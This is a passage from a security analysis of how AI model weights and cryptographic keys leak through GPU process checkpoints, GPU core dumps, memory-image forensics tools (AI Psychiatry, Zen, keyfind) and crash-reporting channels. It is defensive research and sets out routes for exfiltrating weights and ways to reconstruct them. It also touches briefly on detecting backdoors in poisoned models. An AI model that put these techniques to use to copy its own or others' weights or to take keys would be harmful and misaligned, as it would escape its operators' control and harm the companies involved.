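CRIU can then save the program as if it had never used a GPU. This procedure makes two new copies of the weights, one in main memory and one in storage. The copy in main memory disappears if CRIU ends the program after saving it. But an operator can also use the driver feature without CRIU, for instance to free the GPU for another job. The weights then stay in main memory for as long as the program is suspended.

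That copy has no special protection. Finn, in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, tested a demonstration program that keeps a counter on the GPU and increments it with each network packet it receives. When he suspended the program, a new 398 MiB block appeared in its main memory, about 10 MiB more than it had been using on the GPU. He found the program's GPU code and the counter in this block, changed the counter to 424242 and restored the program, which next replied with 424243. Anyone who can write to a suspended program's memory can therefore read and alter its data, much as an attacker on the network can during an unencrypted live migration.

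The block was private anonymous memory, which Linux includes in core dumps by default. A core dump of a suspended inference server should therefore contain the GPU's copy of the weights, although one taken while the server was running would not. A kernel crash dump that includes user data would also contain that copy, as would a memory snapshot of the virtual machine.

The weights may remain in main memory for a time after the program resumes. The driver frees the block, but Linux by default clears a page only when it gives the page to another program. Until then, the weights are in free memory, which virtual machine snapshots and some kernel crash dumps include.

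The plugin for AMD's GPUs, by contrast, never copies the GPU's contents into the program's own memory. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) explains that the plugin asks AMD's kernel driver to pause the program, saves the GPU's buffers and queues to separate files, and then lets the queues resume. The data still passes through temporary buffers in main memory on its way to the files. Arch Linux's *criu-amdgpu-plugin* documents a setting that limits the size of these temporary buffers on machines with more GPU memory than main memory. The plugin therefore leaves one lasting copy, in storage, although fragments may remain in main memory after it has finished.

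### A measured example

Stoyanov and colleagues tested this approach on programs that were training language models. One job was training Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and used 54 GB of memory on a single GPU. They ran it on an H100 and on an older A100, each with 80 GB of memory:

| Stage | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the job | 26.9 s | 24.3 s |
| Job fully stopped | 50.5 s | 122.1 s |
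| Writing memory to storage, while the job is stopped | 47.2 s | 117.6 s |
| Whole checkpoint | 77.4 s | 146.4 s |
| Restoring | 38.8 s | 98.9 s |

Most of the time spent suspending the job seems to be spent copying data from the GPU to main memory. In a separate test with another model, GPT-2 XL, that copy took 28 of the roughly 30 seconds needed to suspend the job. The two machines also had different processors and amounts of main memory, so the table is not a fair comparison of the GPUs.

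The checkpoint of the Llama job came to 55.9 GB, of which 97% was GPU memory. It took 47.2 seconds, or almost 1.2 GB per second. The machine's storage was a hard disk, and a single hard disk can't write that fast, so some of the data was probably still in the kernel's page cache when the measurement ended. If so, main memory briefly held another copy of the weights.

The weights make up only about 16 GB of this checkpoint, at 2 bytes each. Training needs more memory than that for several reasons:

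- Gradients record how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. At 2 bytes each, they take another 16 GB.
- Optimizer state is what the training method remembers from earlier steps. Adam, the most common method, keeps two running averages for every weight.
- Activations are the intermediate results for the batch of text that the model is processing.

Stoyanov and colleagues published no breakdown of the 54 GB. Weights and gradients would account for 32 GB, which leaves 22 GB for everything else. Adam's averages would need 32 GB even at 2 bytes each, so the job must have saved memory, perhaps by using a more compact optimizer or training only some of the weights. It can't have moved much of the optimizer state to main memory, because only about 1.5 GB of the checkpoint came from there.

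Because of this extra data, the size of a checkpoint is a poor guide to the size of the model. GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, but its training job produced a checkpoint of 60.1 GB, larger than the Llama one. Using more GPUs can also increase the number of copies. Training GPT-2 Small on one, two and four A100s produced checkpoints of about 10, 20 and 41 GB. The size grew because each GPU had its own copy of the model, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

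A training checkpoint is also more useful to a thief than the weights alone, because the optimizer state lets the thief resume training from the same point. Training programs often save weights and optimizer state themselves, in files that their operators know to protect. A process checkpoint contains the same data but doesn't look like a model file. It also contains whatever else the program had in memory, such as credentials for the training data storage.

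A pause of 77 seconds would be obvious on a busy inference server, though less so in a training job that runs for weeks. The pause could also become much shorter. Finn found that the slowest part of copying to main memory was the kernel clearing the destination pages. He cut a full cycle of suspending and resuming about 9 GB of GPU memory from 4.5 seconds to 1.2 by giving the driver larger pages that the kernel had already cleared. That cycle didn't include writing to storage.

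### Who can make a checkpoint

CRIU normally runs as root. Linux 5.9 added a narrower privilege, `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE`, which lets an administrator allow checkpoints without granting full control of the machine. AMD's driver requires either this privilege or the much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to save a GPU's state.

NVIDIA's utility appears to have lower requirements. Finn found that it sends commands through a pipe belonging to the target program, and a thread that the driver created in that program does the copying to main memory. He suspended a program running under his own account, apparently without root access. Reading or changing the copy requires either a debugging privilege or a system that lets ordinary users inspect their own running programs. Ubuntu restricts such inspection by default. An intruder who controls only the server's account may therefore be able to move the weights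 into main memory but still need another way to read them.

### From one GPU to several

The first version of NVIDIA's feature worked only on simple programs. Later drivers and CRIU releases have removed several of its limits:

| Capability | First release, 2024 | CRIUgpu tests, early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several GPUs in one machine | Not as a group of processes | Yes, for programs without NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL | Preview for one inference server, vLLM |
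| Several machines | No | No | In development |
| Restoring on other GPUs | No | Only with the same number, type and order of GPUs | Yes, on GPUs with the same type of chip |
| Destination of the GPU's memory | Main memory | Main memory | Main memory, or storage that the calling program chooses |

The last row refers to a newer option in NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*. The driver gives the program that requested the checkpoint direct access to the target's GPU memory, which that program can copy to any destination. This avoids the full copy in main memory, but it lets a second program read all the weights straight from the GPU, so operators have to trust that program as much as the inference server. The option probably arrived with CUDA 13.3, since NVIDIA's *cuda-bindings 13.3.1 Release notes* (2026) say that the instructions for restoring a checkpoint changed in that version.

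Most of the other development has gone into speed. *A parallel path for GPU restore in CRIU* (Du and Yang, 2025) describes a change to the AMD plugin that restores GPU memory and main memory at the same time. This cut the restore time of a test program by 34% when the checkpoint was already in the page cache, but by only 8% when it had to come from disk. CRIU included the change in version 4.2 (CRIU, 2025). A later release adds compression and faster reading of checkpoint files, according to CRIU's release notes. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues) presents a system built at Tsinghua University that supports incremental GPU checkpoints, which save only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. According to the paper, earlier tools did this poorly. For an inference server, the first file of a series would therefore contain the weights and the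 rest mostly would not.

The remaining limits do not protect all large models. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples runs on four GPUs, so checkpointing it is still experimental. But a model with more parameters can fit on one GPU if each parameter is stored in fewer bits. NVIDIA has checkpointed gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, on a single GPU.

### Container checkpoints

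Operators usually run AI servers in containers, and the common container tools can call CRIU. Podman, which runs containers on one machine, requires root access for checkpoints. By default it stops the container and keeps the checkpoint files with the container's other data. The `--export` option writes an archive to a path the operator chooses, and `--create-image` packages the checkpoint as a container image. Podman doesn't upload either by itself, but the operator can push the image to a registry, a server from which other machines can download it.

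Kubernetes takes checkpoint requests through the kubelet, its agent on each machine. The kubelet passes the request to the container software, which calls a lower-level program that runs CRIU. Kubernetes has enabled this interface by default since version 1.30, according to CRIU's documentation. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* states that not every cluster user can call the interface, because the kubelet applies its own access rules. An example in Kubernetes (2022) uses an administrator's certificate to call it.

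The kubelet stores the checkpoint as a tar archive in `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints` on the machine where the container runs. In a directory listing that martinheinz.dev published in 2022, only root could read or write the archive. The original container was still running afterwards in the same demonstration, so its users may notice only a pause. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008* describes the feature's original purpose as forensic. An investigator can copy a suspicious container and restore the copy elsewhere without shutting down the original.

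An administrator who wants to restore the container on another machine can convert the archive to an image and push it to a registry, which the kubelet doesn't do itself. Some container software can start a container directly from such an image. The root-only permission applies only to the file on the original machine, so anyone allowed to download the image from the registry can read the memory in it, unless someone encrypted the checkpoint first.

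The archive also includes files that the container has created or changed since it started. If the server downloaded its weights into the container's own file system, they may be in the archive twice, once as a file and once as memory.

Kubernetes may soon make checkpoints much more common. *KEP-5823* proposes built-in support for saving and restoring whole pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. Its stated uses are faster startup and fault recovery, which would mean making checkpoints routinely instead of only during an occasional investigation.

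### Checkpoints that start models faster

Companies already use GPU checkpoints to speed up startup, much as AWS Lambda uses memory snapshots. The time saved can be greater for an inference server, which may need minutes to load its libraries, read the weights and compile code for the GPU.

NVIDIA announced a tool for this, Dynamo Snapshot, in May 2026. It starts a server, waits until the model is ready and saves a checkpoint before the server receives any requests. An agent with full privileges on each machine writes the checkpoint to shared storage, so the server doesn't need those privileges. Other machines can then restore the checkpoint from shared storage. NVIDIA chose not to put these checkpoints into container images, which keeps them out of registries. According to NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, startup takes about 10 seconds from a checkpoint, compared with about a minute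 without one.

What a checkpoint contains depends on when the operator makes it. Once a server is handling requests, its GPU also holds a key-value (KV) cache of numbers computed from the conversations in progress. A checkpoint made then could expose users' data as well as the model. Dynamo Snapshot avoids this by saving the server before it has any users.

It also discards the empty cache to save space. After loading the weights, inference servers commonly reserve most of the remaining GPU memory for this cache. Discarding the cache reduced the checkpoint of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB).

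The same saving applies to the 70-billion-parameter example. Suppose its server uses 72 GB on each of its four GPUs, 35 GB for weights and the rest for the cache. A full checkpoint would contain 288 GB from the GPUs and 152 GB from the processes' main memory, or 440 GB in all. Without the cache, it would be 292 GB and still contain two complete copies of the weights, because these processes also kept the weights in private buffers after loading them.

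NVIDIA is working on a version that puts most of the weights in a separate file, so that the machine can load them while CRIU restores everything else. Its measurements show how the data divides:

| Model | Single checkpoint | Checkpoint without most weights | Separate weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 GiB | 4.3 GiB | 1.2 GiB |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 GiB | 4.8 GiB | 15 GiB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 GiB | 6.7 GiB | 74 GiB |

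The separate file would be more convenient for a thief because it is smaller than the full checkpoint and consists mostly of weights. But the separation also lets an operator restrict access to the weight file and treat the rest as less valuable, though the rest may still contain keys. In mid-2026 this version was disabled in normal installations.

A checkpoint also preserves the credentials that the server had when it started. NVIDIA's manual lists missing secrets as a common reason for a checkpoint to fail, so operators need to give the server its usual secrets before checkpointing it. The restored program continues with its old settings, even if the operator has since supplied new ones. As with AWS Lambda's snapshots, replacing a password doesn't remove the old one from the checkpoint. When an operator deletes a deployment, Dynamo Snapshot by default also deletes the checkpoints it made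 automatically for that deployment, but the operator can choose to keep them.

Modal, which rents out computing by the second, uses the same driver feature on a larger scale. In three months it restored programs from combined main-memory and GPU snapshots more than 15 million times, according to daily.dev's summary of a company post. In tests with a small model, snapshots and other improvements cut the average startup from about 95 seconds to 14. Modal's *Memory Snapshots* still describes GPU snapshots as an alpha feature. A snapshot works only on the kind of machine that created it, so each program needs two or three, and a model loaded before the snapshot ends up in several files.

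Modal also warns that its snapshots do not make loading the weights faster, because snapshots and ordinary model files come from the same storage system. The snapshots save time by skipping work such as importing libraries and compiling code. An operator of such a system could load the weights after restoring the snapshot and probably lose little speed, if the server's software can do the compilation without the weights.

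### GPU core dumps

NVIDIA's driver can also write a GPU core dump, an image of the GPU's state for use in a debugger. The dump can't be used to restart a program, but by default it includes the GPU's global memory, the large main memory that holds the weights. It also includes shared memory, which is small and close to the processing units, and local memory, which holds each GPU thread's private data.

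GPU core dumps are off unless someone sets an environment variable before starting the program. The main options in NVIDIA's debugger documentation are:

| Setting | Effect | Weights in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=1` | Writes a dump when GPU code fails, for example by using an invalid address | Yes |
| `CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP=1` | Lets a user request a dump of a running program by writing to a named pipe | Yes |
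| `CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP=1` | Leaves out global, shared and local memory | No, except for values in use |
| `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS` with `skip_global_memory` | Leaves out global memory only | Only small fragments |

The last two settings change what a dump contains but don't turn dumps on. Fragments of the weights can remain because the GPU moves weights into shared memory and registers to calculate with them. An H100 has about 30 MB of shared memory, less than a thousandth of the 35 GB of weights on each GPU in the example. With the default contents, a dump from one of that server's processes could be 72 GB and include that process's whole quarter of the model.

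The settings that control ordinary core dumps don't apply to GPU core dumps. The driver writes the file itself, usually in the program's working directory, so the kernel's filter doesn't affect it and systemd doesn't limit its size or delete it later. An administrator who has turned off core dumps on a machine may still get GPU core dumps if a developer has left the variable set in a container's configuration. By default, the driver aborts the program after writing the GPU dump, which can produce an ordinary core dump as well.

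Developers can usually debug a crash without the weights. A 2025 debugging guide from the vLLM developers recommends turning on dumps for GPU exceptions but leaving out global, shared, local and constant memory. The resulting file is still enough to find the line of code that failed, and it takes far less time to write. A developer who suspects that the data caused the failure may need the full dump, but can often reproduce the problem with a model that isn't secret.

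## Recovering keys and models from a memory image

A memory image has no index, so whoever has it must pick out the keys and weights from the program code, text and leftover data around them. A key is tiny, but it follows patterns that almost nothing else in memory follows. A large model is easy to locate because it takes up so much space, but it is harder to put back together.

### Finding keys by their randomness

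Programs generate keys at random so that nobody can guess them, which makes keys look unlike most of the data around them. *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys* (Shamir and van Someren, 1999) proposed searching for regions of high entropy, where the data is unusually unpredictable. A rough measure of entropy is the number of different byte values in a short stretch of memory. A stretch of 64 random bytes contains about 57 of the 256 possible values on average, while 64 characters of English text contain only about 20.

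Compressed files also look random, so this test raises many false alarms. It could raise far more on the inference server from the earlier examples. If that server decrypts its weight files itself, the page cache holds 140 GB of encrypted data that looks as random as a key. The test is therefore better for ruling out regions of memory than for identifying a key.

### Finding AES keys by their schedule

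AES, the most common cipher for disks and files, expands each key into a longer series of "round keys" called the key schedule. A 16-byte key becomes 176 bytes and a 32-byte key becomes 240. Programs usually compute the schedule once and keep it in memory while they use the key. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues used the schedule to find keys in *Lest We Remember* (2008), because each part of the schedule determines the next.

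The AES standard includes an example key. In hexadecimal, with four bytes in each cell, its schedule begins:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key itself | 2b7e1516 | 28aed2a6 | abf71588 | 09cf4f3c |
| Next round key | a0fafe17 | 88542cb1 | 23a33939 | 2a6c7605 |

In columns 2 to 4, each entry in the lower row is the XOR of the entry above it and the entry to its left. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so 28aed2a6 XOR a0fafe17 is 88542cb1. In column 1, the lower entry is the XOR of the entry above it and a scrambled copy of the last entry in the row above. The full schedule for a 16-byte key has 11 rows linked in this way.

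Halderman's group wrote a program called `keyfind` that starts at every byte of the image in turn. It treats the next 176 or 240 bytes as an AES key schedule and counts the bits that break the key expansion rules. If few or no bits break them, it reports a key. The search doesn't depend on which software used the key or where that software keeps it.

False matches are very unlikely. A 512 GB image has about 512 billion starting positions, and four bytes can have 4.3 billion values, so if the contents were random, a check of one four-byte entry would succeed by chance at about 120 positions. Checking a second entry would reduce the chance of any false match to about 3 in 100 million, and a 16-byte key's schedule has 40 entries to check. Real memory is more repetitive than random data, so `keyfind` also applies a quick entropy test.

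Halderman and colleagues allowed for errors because they took their images from memory chips that had briefly lost power, which flips some of the bits. They could reconstruct nearly any 16-byte key within seconds even if 10% of the bits had decayed. Dumps and snapshots are normally exact copies, so they are easier. The method is also useful on leftover data, since it recovered parts of old key schedules that another program had begun to overwrite.

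"Lest We Remember: Cold Boot Attacks on Encryption Keys" reports finding AES keys for all five disk encryption products tested. For BitLocker, a fully automated attack took about 25 minutes, from imaging a laptop's 2 GB of memory to opening its disk. Loop-AES kept an inverted copy of each key schedule so that no key would leave a permanent trace in the memory chips, but the second copy made its keys easier to recognise.

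One of the five was dm-crypt, the Linux kernel's built-in disk encryption. This supports the earlier argument that a kernel crash dump can contain a disk's key even at level 31, although the researchers searched an image of all memory, not a filtered dump.

Some ciphers, such as ChaCha20, which WireGuard uses, have no key schedule of this kind. A thief can then try the bytes at every possible position as the key, using them to decrypt data whose contents are partly predictable, such as the start of a weight file. If keys begin only at multiples of four bytes, a 512 GB image has 128 billion candidates. At 10 million attempts per second, testing them all would take about three and a half hours.

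### Finding RSA keys by their format

An RSA private key is longer than an AES key, and programs often store it in a standard format. Halderman and colleagues tried three searches on the memory of an Apache web server:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| The modulus, a large number that appears in both the public and the private key | Several matches, all of them real copies of the server's public or private key |
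| Labels that some file formats attach to RSA keys | Only false alarms |
| The opening bytes of the standard private key format | Several copies of the private key and no false alarms |

The modulus search works because a web server gives its public key to anyone who connects. The format search doesn't need the public key and looks for the byte 30, followed a few bytes later by 02 01 00 02. For keys stored in some other way, Shamir and van Someren suggested multiplying neighbouring blocks of memory, since the modulus is the product of two primes in the private key.

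An organisation that still has a key can search an old dump for it. Microsoft could have checked a surviving dump from April 2021 this way. Scanning for unknown keys is harder. A scanner that recognises only the text labels in ordinary key files would miss a key that a program keeps in binary form. Microsoft hasn't published how its credential scanner worked, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have recognised the Storm-0558 key in a dump.

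### Why GPU memory is hard to read by itself

Each layer of a model has one or more tensors, which are grids of numbers. The GPU stores a tensor as a run of numbers, without its name or shape. A run of 16,777,216 numbers could be a 4,096 by 4,096 grid or a 2,048 by 8,192 one, and another tensor may begin right after it. The program running the model keeps the names, shapes and addresses in main memory. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) considered it impossible to tell where tensors start and end in GPU memory without those records.

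Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, take the opposite view. They argue that PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so an attacker could infer the weights' shapes from the raw memory. They base this partly on Hermes, an earlier attack that reconstructed models from the traffic between processor and GPU. That traffic includes commands as well as data, so it probably reveals more than a memory image does.

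*GPUBreach* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an attack that lets one program read another's memory on a shared GPU. The researchers calculated simple statistics for each layer of a language model, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of known models. Three versions of Llama 2 scored 0.99 out of 1 against the Llama 2 reference, and no higher than 0.29 against Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma. Copying the memory took about a minute and a half, and identifying the model took 15 minutes. The researchers left recovering a working model to future work.

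If the model belongs to an open family, identifying it may be the hardest step in recovering it, because the published design gives the shape and order of every tensor. A thief could therefore probably rebuild a privately fine-tuned version of Llama from GPU memory alone. A model with a secret design would be harder to rebuild, since the thief would have to infer the tensor shapes from the values in memory.

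A GPU checkpoint avoids this problem because it also contains the program's main memory, which holds the names, shapes and addresses. NVIDIA's Dynamo snapshots also save the table of GPU addresses, according to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026). A thief with a GPU core dump also needs an image of main memory from the same run, because the addresses change each time the program starts.

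*CloakLM* shuffles weights within GPU memory so that a raw copy makes little sense. The program still needs a record of the true order, so shuffling would only weakly protect the weights in a checkpoint that also contains that record. Jain and colleagues don't claim to stop an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system.

### How AI Psychiatry rebuilds a model

AI Psychiatry, or AiP, is a forensic tool that combines an image of main memory with one of GPU memory. In its tests the GPU image was a core dump of the kind that a user can request from NVIDIA's driver. The tool works in six steps:

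1. It follows the kernel's list of running processes to the Python program, then finds `_PyRuntime`, the structure in which the Python interpreter records its own state.
2. From there it reaches the garbage collector, the part of Python that keeps track of objects so that it can free unused ones. AiP searches those objects for one built like a model.
3. It reads the model object layer by layer and collects the names, shapes and number of weights.
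4. It finds the record for each tensor. PyTorch's objects point to these records directly. TensorFlow's often don't, so AiP searches the program's memory for records with the right name and shape, and discards any that are damaged or no longer in use.
5. It checks whether the address in each record falls within a region of GPU memory. If so, it reads the weights from the GPU image.
6. It creates an empty model of the same design in a new process and fills it with the recovered weights.

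For example, the first layer of MobileNetV1, an image recognition model, has the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. AiP found three records that might have described this layer. Two had addresses outside the valid GPU regions and were no longer in use, which left one.

Oygenblik and colleagues report recovering all 30 models they tested, including every layer and weight. The rebuilt models had exactly the same accuracy on test data as the originals. The 30 models came from running five basic designs on three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, so the result covers more variety in software than in models. All of them ran on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

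The largest model recovered, a version of the image model ResNet-152, had 94,583,573 weights. Recovering it took 21,307 seconds (almost six hours) on TensorFlow 2.2 and 9,551 seconds (about 2.7 hours) on version 2.3. A PyTorch version with 60 million weights took between 8 and 11 minutes. The time seems to depend mainly on how the software arranges its records. On TensorFlow 2.3, a text model with fewer than 3 million weights took slightly longer than ResNet-152.

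### How Zen recovers the code as well

If a model's developers wrote custom layers, the recovered weights and shapes are not enough to run it. It also needs the code for those layers, which AiP doesn't recover. Zen, which Oygenblik and several of the same colleagues presented in 2026, recovers that code.

Python compiles each function into bytecode, simple instructions that the interpreter runs, and keeps the bytecode in memory. Zen collects all of it and then picks out the functions that the model's layers use. In one drone's vision system, 342 of the 59,054 functions in memory belonged to the model. Zen compares those functions and the model's structure with a library of known open models to find the one that the developers started from, a step called attribution. It then installs that base model and patches it with the functions that the developers changed or added.

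Oygenblik and colleagues tested Zen on 21 models, and it attributed every one correctly. MobileNetV3's developers had changed 83.3% of the functions that make up the model, the largest share among the 21, and Llama 3's had changed 74%. All 21 models ran again after patching, with the same or nearly the same performance. The researchers judged the Llama models' performance by reading their output for 100 text samples.

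The perfect attribution score is less impressive because seven of the 21 models were the base models already in Zen's library, and the other 14 descended from those seven. A company's model with no open ancestor would match nothing in the library, and Zen would have no base model to patch.

Llama 3 was also the largest model, with 8.0 billion weights on one A6000 GPU, about 85 times as many as AiP's largest. But the paper describes imaging only main memory, and doesn't explain how Zen obtained any weights that were on the GPU. The paper is good evidence that Zen can recover the code of a modern language model, but weaker evidence that anyone has recovered 8 billion weights from a GPU image.

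Encrypting a model file doesn't stop either tool, because both read the decrypted copy in memory. Oygenblik and colleagues compare Zen with four earlier tools that analyse the program file instead, none of which work if that file is encrypted.

### What investigators can do with these tools

Both tools were made for investigators, who may have no other way to examine a model. Some systems keep learning after installation, so the only copy of the current model is in the device's memory. The AiP paper gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. An investigator would want to know whether someone had planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misread any sign with a certain mark on it.

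Oygenblik and colleagues simulated this by slowly feeding poisoned images to models as they learned. They then tested two ways of finding the backdoor. A method that could only send images to the model and observe its answers took around two days per model and found none of the backdoors. A method that examined the recovered weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model in about an hour and a half, with four false alarms. Recovering the model took up to six hours, but the second method was still much faster with that time included.

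Zen can also help enforce software licences. Its developers used YoloV10, a legitimate vision model, as a stand-in for a suspected copy of YoloV8. The two models' structures scored only 0.34 for similarity, but their code scored 0.92, which would be useful evidence in court. This wouldn't prove that anyone had stolen a particular set of weights, because Zen's attribution ignores their values. An AI company that suspected such a theft would have to compare the recovered weights with its own.

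### How far this carries to a frontier model

Nobody has published a recovery of a frontier model from memory images. The table separates what the AiP and Zen tests covered from what seems likely for a frontier model.

| Obstacle | What the tests covered | What seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 94.6 million for AiP, 8.0 billion for Zen | More data to copy, but not necessarily much more to analyse |
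| Weights split over many machines | One GPU | Possible with an image of every part |
| Compressed number formats | No tests reported | Needs changes to the tools |
| Server written in C or C++ | Python only | Needs a new tool |
| Custom framework | PyTorch and TensorFlow | Needs reverse engineering or inside knowledge |
| Hardware memory encryption | Assumed absent | Can make the image unreadable |

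A model's size alone probably doesn't make the analysis much harder, because larger models mostly have larger tensors rather than many more of them. AiP followed 940 pointers into GPU memory to rebuild ResNet-152 on TensorFlow, whereas Llama 3 has only 291 tensors in its 8-billion-weight version and 723 in its 70-billion-weight version. Models that contain many "expert" networks can have far more.

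Splitting the weights makes theft harder mainly because the thief needs more images. Servers often cut each large tensor into pieces, one for each GPU. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 grid might become four grids of 2,048 by 8,192. The shape of the pieces shows which way the software cut the grid, and each process normally has a number that gives its place in the order. The weights don't change while a model answers requests, so the images can come from different moments. They could even come from different copies of the server, if the copies run the same version of the model and split it the same way.

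Compressed formats make each number harder to read. Suppose a server stores weights in 4 bits each, two to a byte. The byte 7a contains the numbers 7 and 10. The software might subtract 8 from each and multiply by a scale of 0.01, which gives weights of -0.01 and 0.02. The scales are stored in a separate tensor, often one for every few dozen weights, so a thief needs both tensors and the rule for combining them. AiP reads weights as ordinary decimal numbers and checks how many it has found, so it would have to be adapted. But a thief who can run the same server software may not need to unpack anything, since that software already reads the compressed weights.

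A server written entirely in C++ has no Python garbage collector that a tool could use to find the model. Oygenblik and colleagues discuss how to extend Zen to such programs but haven't built that version. The existing tools are better suited to the many inference servers, including vLLM, that combine Python with compiled code.

A custom framework would delay an outsider for longer. AiP needed only three to five new data structure definitions to support another version of PyTorch or TensorFlow, but an outsider would have to work out how a completely new framework arranges models in memory. The company's own engineers would already know this. A thief also has an easier task than the developers of a forensic tool, who want it to work on models they have never seen. The thief's method has to work only once, on one company's software, and the thief can keep trying on a copy of the image without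 the company noticing.

Hardware memory encryption can prevent anyone from getting a readable image. Oygenblik and colleagues expect AiP to work normally on memory from a protected area if an investigator can obtain that memory decrypted.

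## How memory images leave the machine

Most memory images leave a machine through routine maintenance. An administrator collects crashes on a central server, Windows reports a fault to Microsoft, or a backup program copies the directory that holds the dumps. Each recipient has a reason to receive the file, but usually not the secrets in it. Less routinely, memory images leave through a web address that serves a program's memory to anyone who requests it, which led to the Volkswagen and TeleMessage leaks described below.

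| Route | Who can read the image | How long it lasts | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company crash server | Its administrators, often developers too | Until someone deletes it or space runs out | Encrypted transfer, if the administrator chose it |
| Software maker's crash reporting | Staff who work on crashes | The maker decides | Encrypted upload, limits on the kind of dump |
| Fedora's shared debugging server | The server's administrators | Until the debugging job ends | Encrypted upload; a password for the results |
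| Support case | Support engineers and others with access to the case | Often as long as the vendor keeps the case | The vendor's access rules |
| Backup | Anyone who can restore files from it | Often months or years | Encryption of the backup |
| Diagnostic web endpoint | Anyone who can reach it, if it has no login | As long as the person who downloaded it likes | A login or a firewall |

### Crash servers and backups

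Collecting dumps in one place saves developers from logging in to every machine that crashes. On Linux, kdump can send a vmcore to another machine over SSH, which encrypts it, or write it to a network folder over NFS, which traditionally doesn't. ABRT, a crash-reporting tool used on Fedora, can upload crashes by scp, http or ftp, according to its *Documentation for administrators*. The scp protocol encrypts the data, but ftp and plain http leave it readable to anyone on the route.

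The scp instructions set up an upload account that can add files to the collection directory but can't list those already there, which makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to find other machines' dumps. This doesn't help if the intruder takes over the collection server, which may hold secrets from every machine that has crashed. Microsoft suspects, without proof, that Storm-0558 took its key from a shared debugging environment.

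Backups can keep copies of dumps after the originals are deleted. Linux stores most dumps under `/var`, which full-system backups normally include. If a backup runs the night after a crash and systemd deletes the core dump a few days later, the copy lasts as long as the company keeps that backup. Even if the backup is encrypted, an employee with permission to restore files can read the dump. Administrators can avoid the problem by excluding the dump directories from backups.

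### What Windows sends to Microsoft

When a program crashes, Windows Error Reporting (WER) collects data about the fault and builds a report. According to Microsoft, the report can include a minidump (a small file describing the program's state) and, if Microsoft's engineers need it, more of the program's heap.

Whether the dump leaves the computer depends mainly on a privacy setting. Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* divides diagnostic data into "required" and "optional". With only required data turned on, Windows reports to Microsoft that a crash produced a dump file but does not send the file without further permission. Optional data can include the state of memory at the time of the crash, and Microsoft warns that this may unintentionally include parts of a file the user had open. Microsoft collects some optional data from only a sample of devices, so Windows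 may not send every dump even when optional data is turned on.

When optional data is on, Windows may by default send full dumps or dumps of a program's heap, according to Tenable's security checklist *CIS MS Windows 10 Enterprise Level 1 v2.0.0.audit*. An administrator can use a policy called Limit Dump Collection to restrict Windows to small kernel dumps and small "triage" dumps of programs. The checklist recommends the policy because it reduces the risk of sending secrets, though it doesn't remove that risk.

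Microsoft's *Windows Error Reporting and Windows diagnostics enablement guidance* includes turning on optional data in its main instructions but lists limiting dumps as an optional step. An administrator who follows only the main instructions therefore gets the more revealing setting.

Asking users for consent is a weak safeguard for secrets in memory. According to Microsoft's privacy statement for error reporting, users can look at a report before sending it, but some files may not be readable. A dump is one of those files, and few users could tell whether it contained a key. Users who choose automatic reporting don't see the report.

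### The interception of Windows crash reports

In 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting Windows crash reports. According to the passage quoted in Schneier (2017), *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information*, the agency's hacking unit could select a computer anywhere in the world by an identifier such as its IP address, and the computer's crash reports then gave the unit an opportunity to spy on it. An NSA document parodied the Windows error message, warning that a foreign intelligence system might intercept the report to "better exploit your machine", according to CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows*. Microsoft replied that crash reports contained limited information and that it would have "significant concerns" if the allegations were true.

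WER sent reports in two stages. Basic details, such as which program or driver had failed, went first without encryption, and any detailed information followed over an encrypted connection. Microsoft's *The first stage of the WER protocol is not SSL encrypted* describes a later update that encrypted the basic details too. The update was for Windows 7, Vista and the server versions of that period, and its files are dated January 2014.

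An eavesdropper who could only read unencrypted traffic would therefore have seen the basic details but not the dumps. Those details are useful for planning an attack because they reveal which software a machine runs and where it fails. eWeek's *NSA Sifted Crash Dump Data in Search of App Vulnerabilities* cites the security company Websense as saying that attackers can use crash reports to learn about systems they can't otherwise reach. The press accounts are much stronger evidence of that kind of reconnaissance than of the NSA recovering keys from memory images.

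Current versions of Windows send the reports over HTTPS and accept only particular certificates from the server (certificate pinning), so an attacker with a forged certificate can't easily pose as Microsoft to collect dumps.

### Crash reporting on Ubuntu and Fedora

Ubuntu's crash handler, Apport, can attach a core dump to a bug report. Ubuntu turns this off by default in stable releases, partly because dumps can contain passwords and credit card numbers. In development releases, Apport shows users what it will send, and by default only the team that sorts bug reports can see the submitted report.

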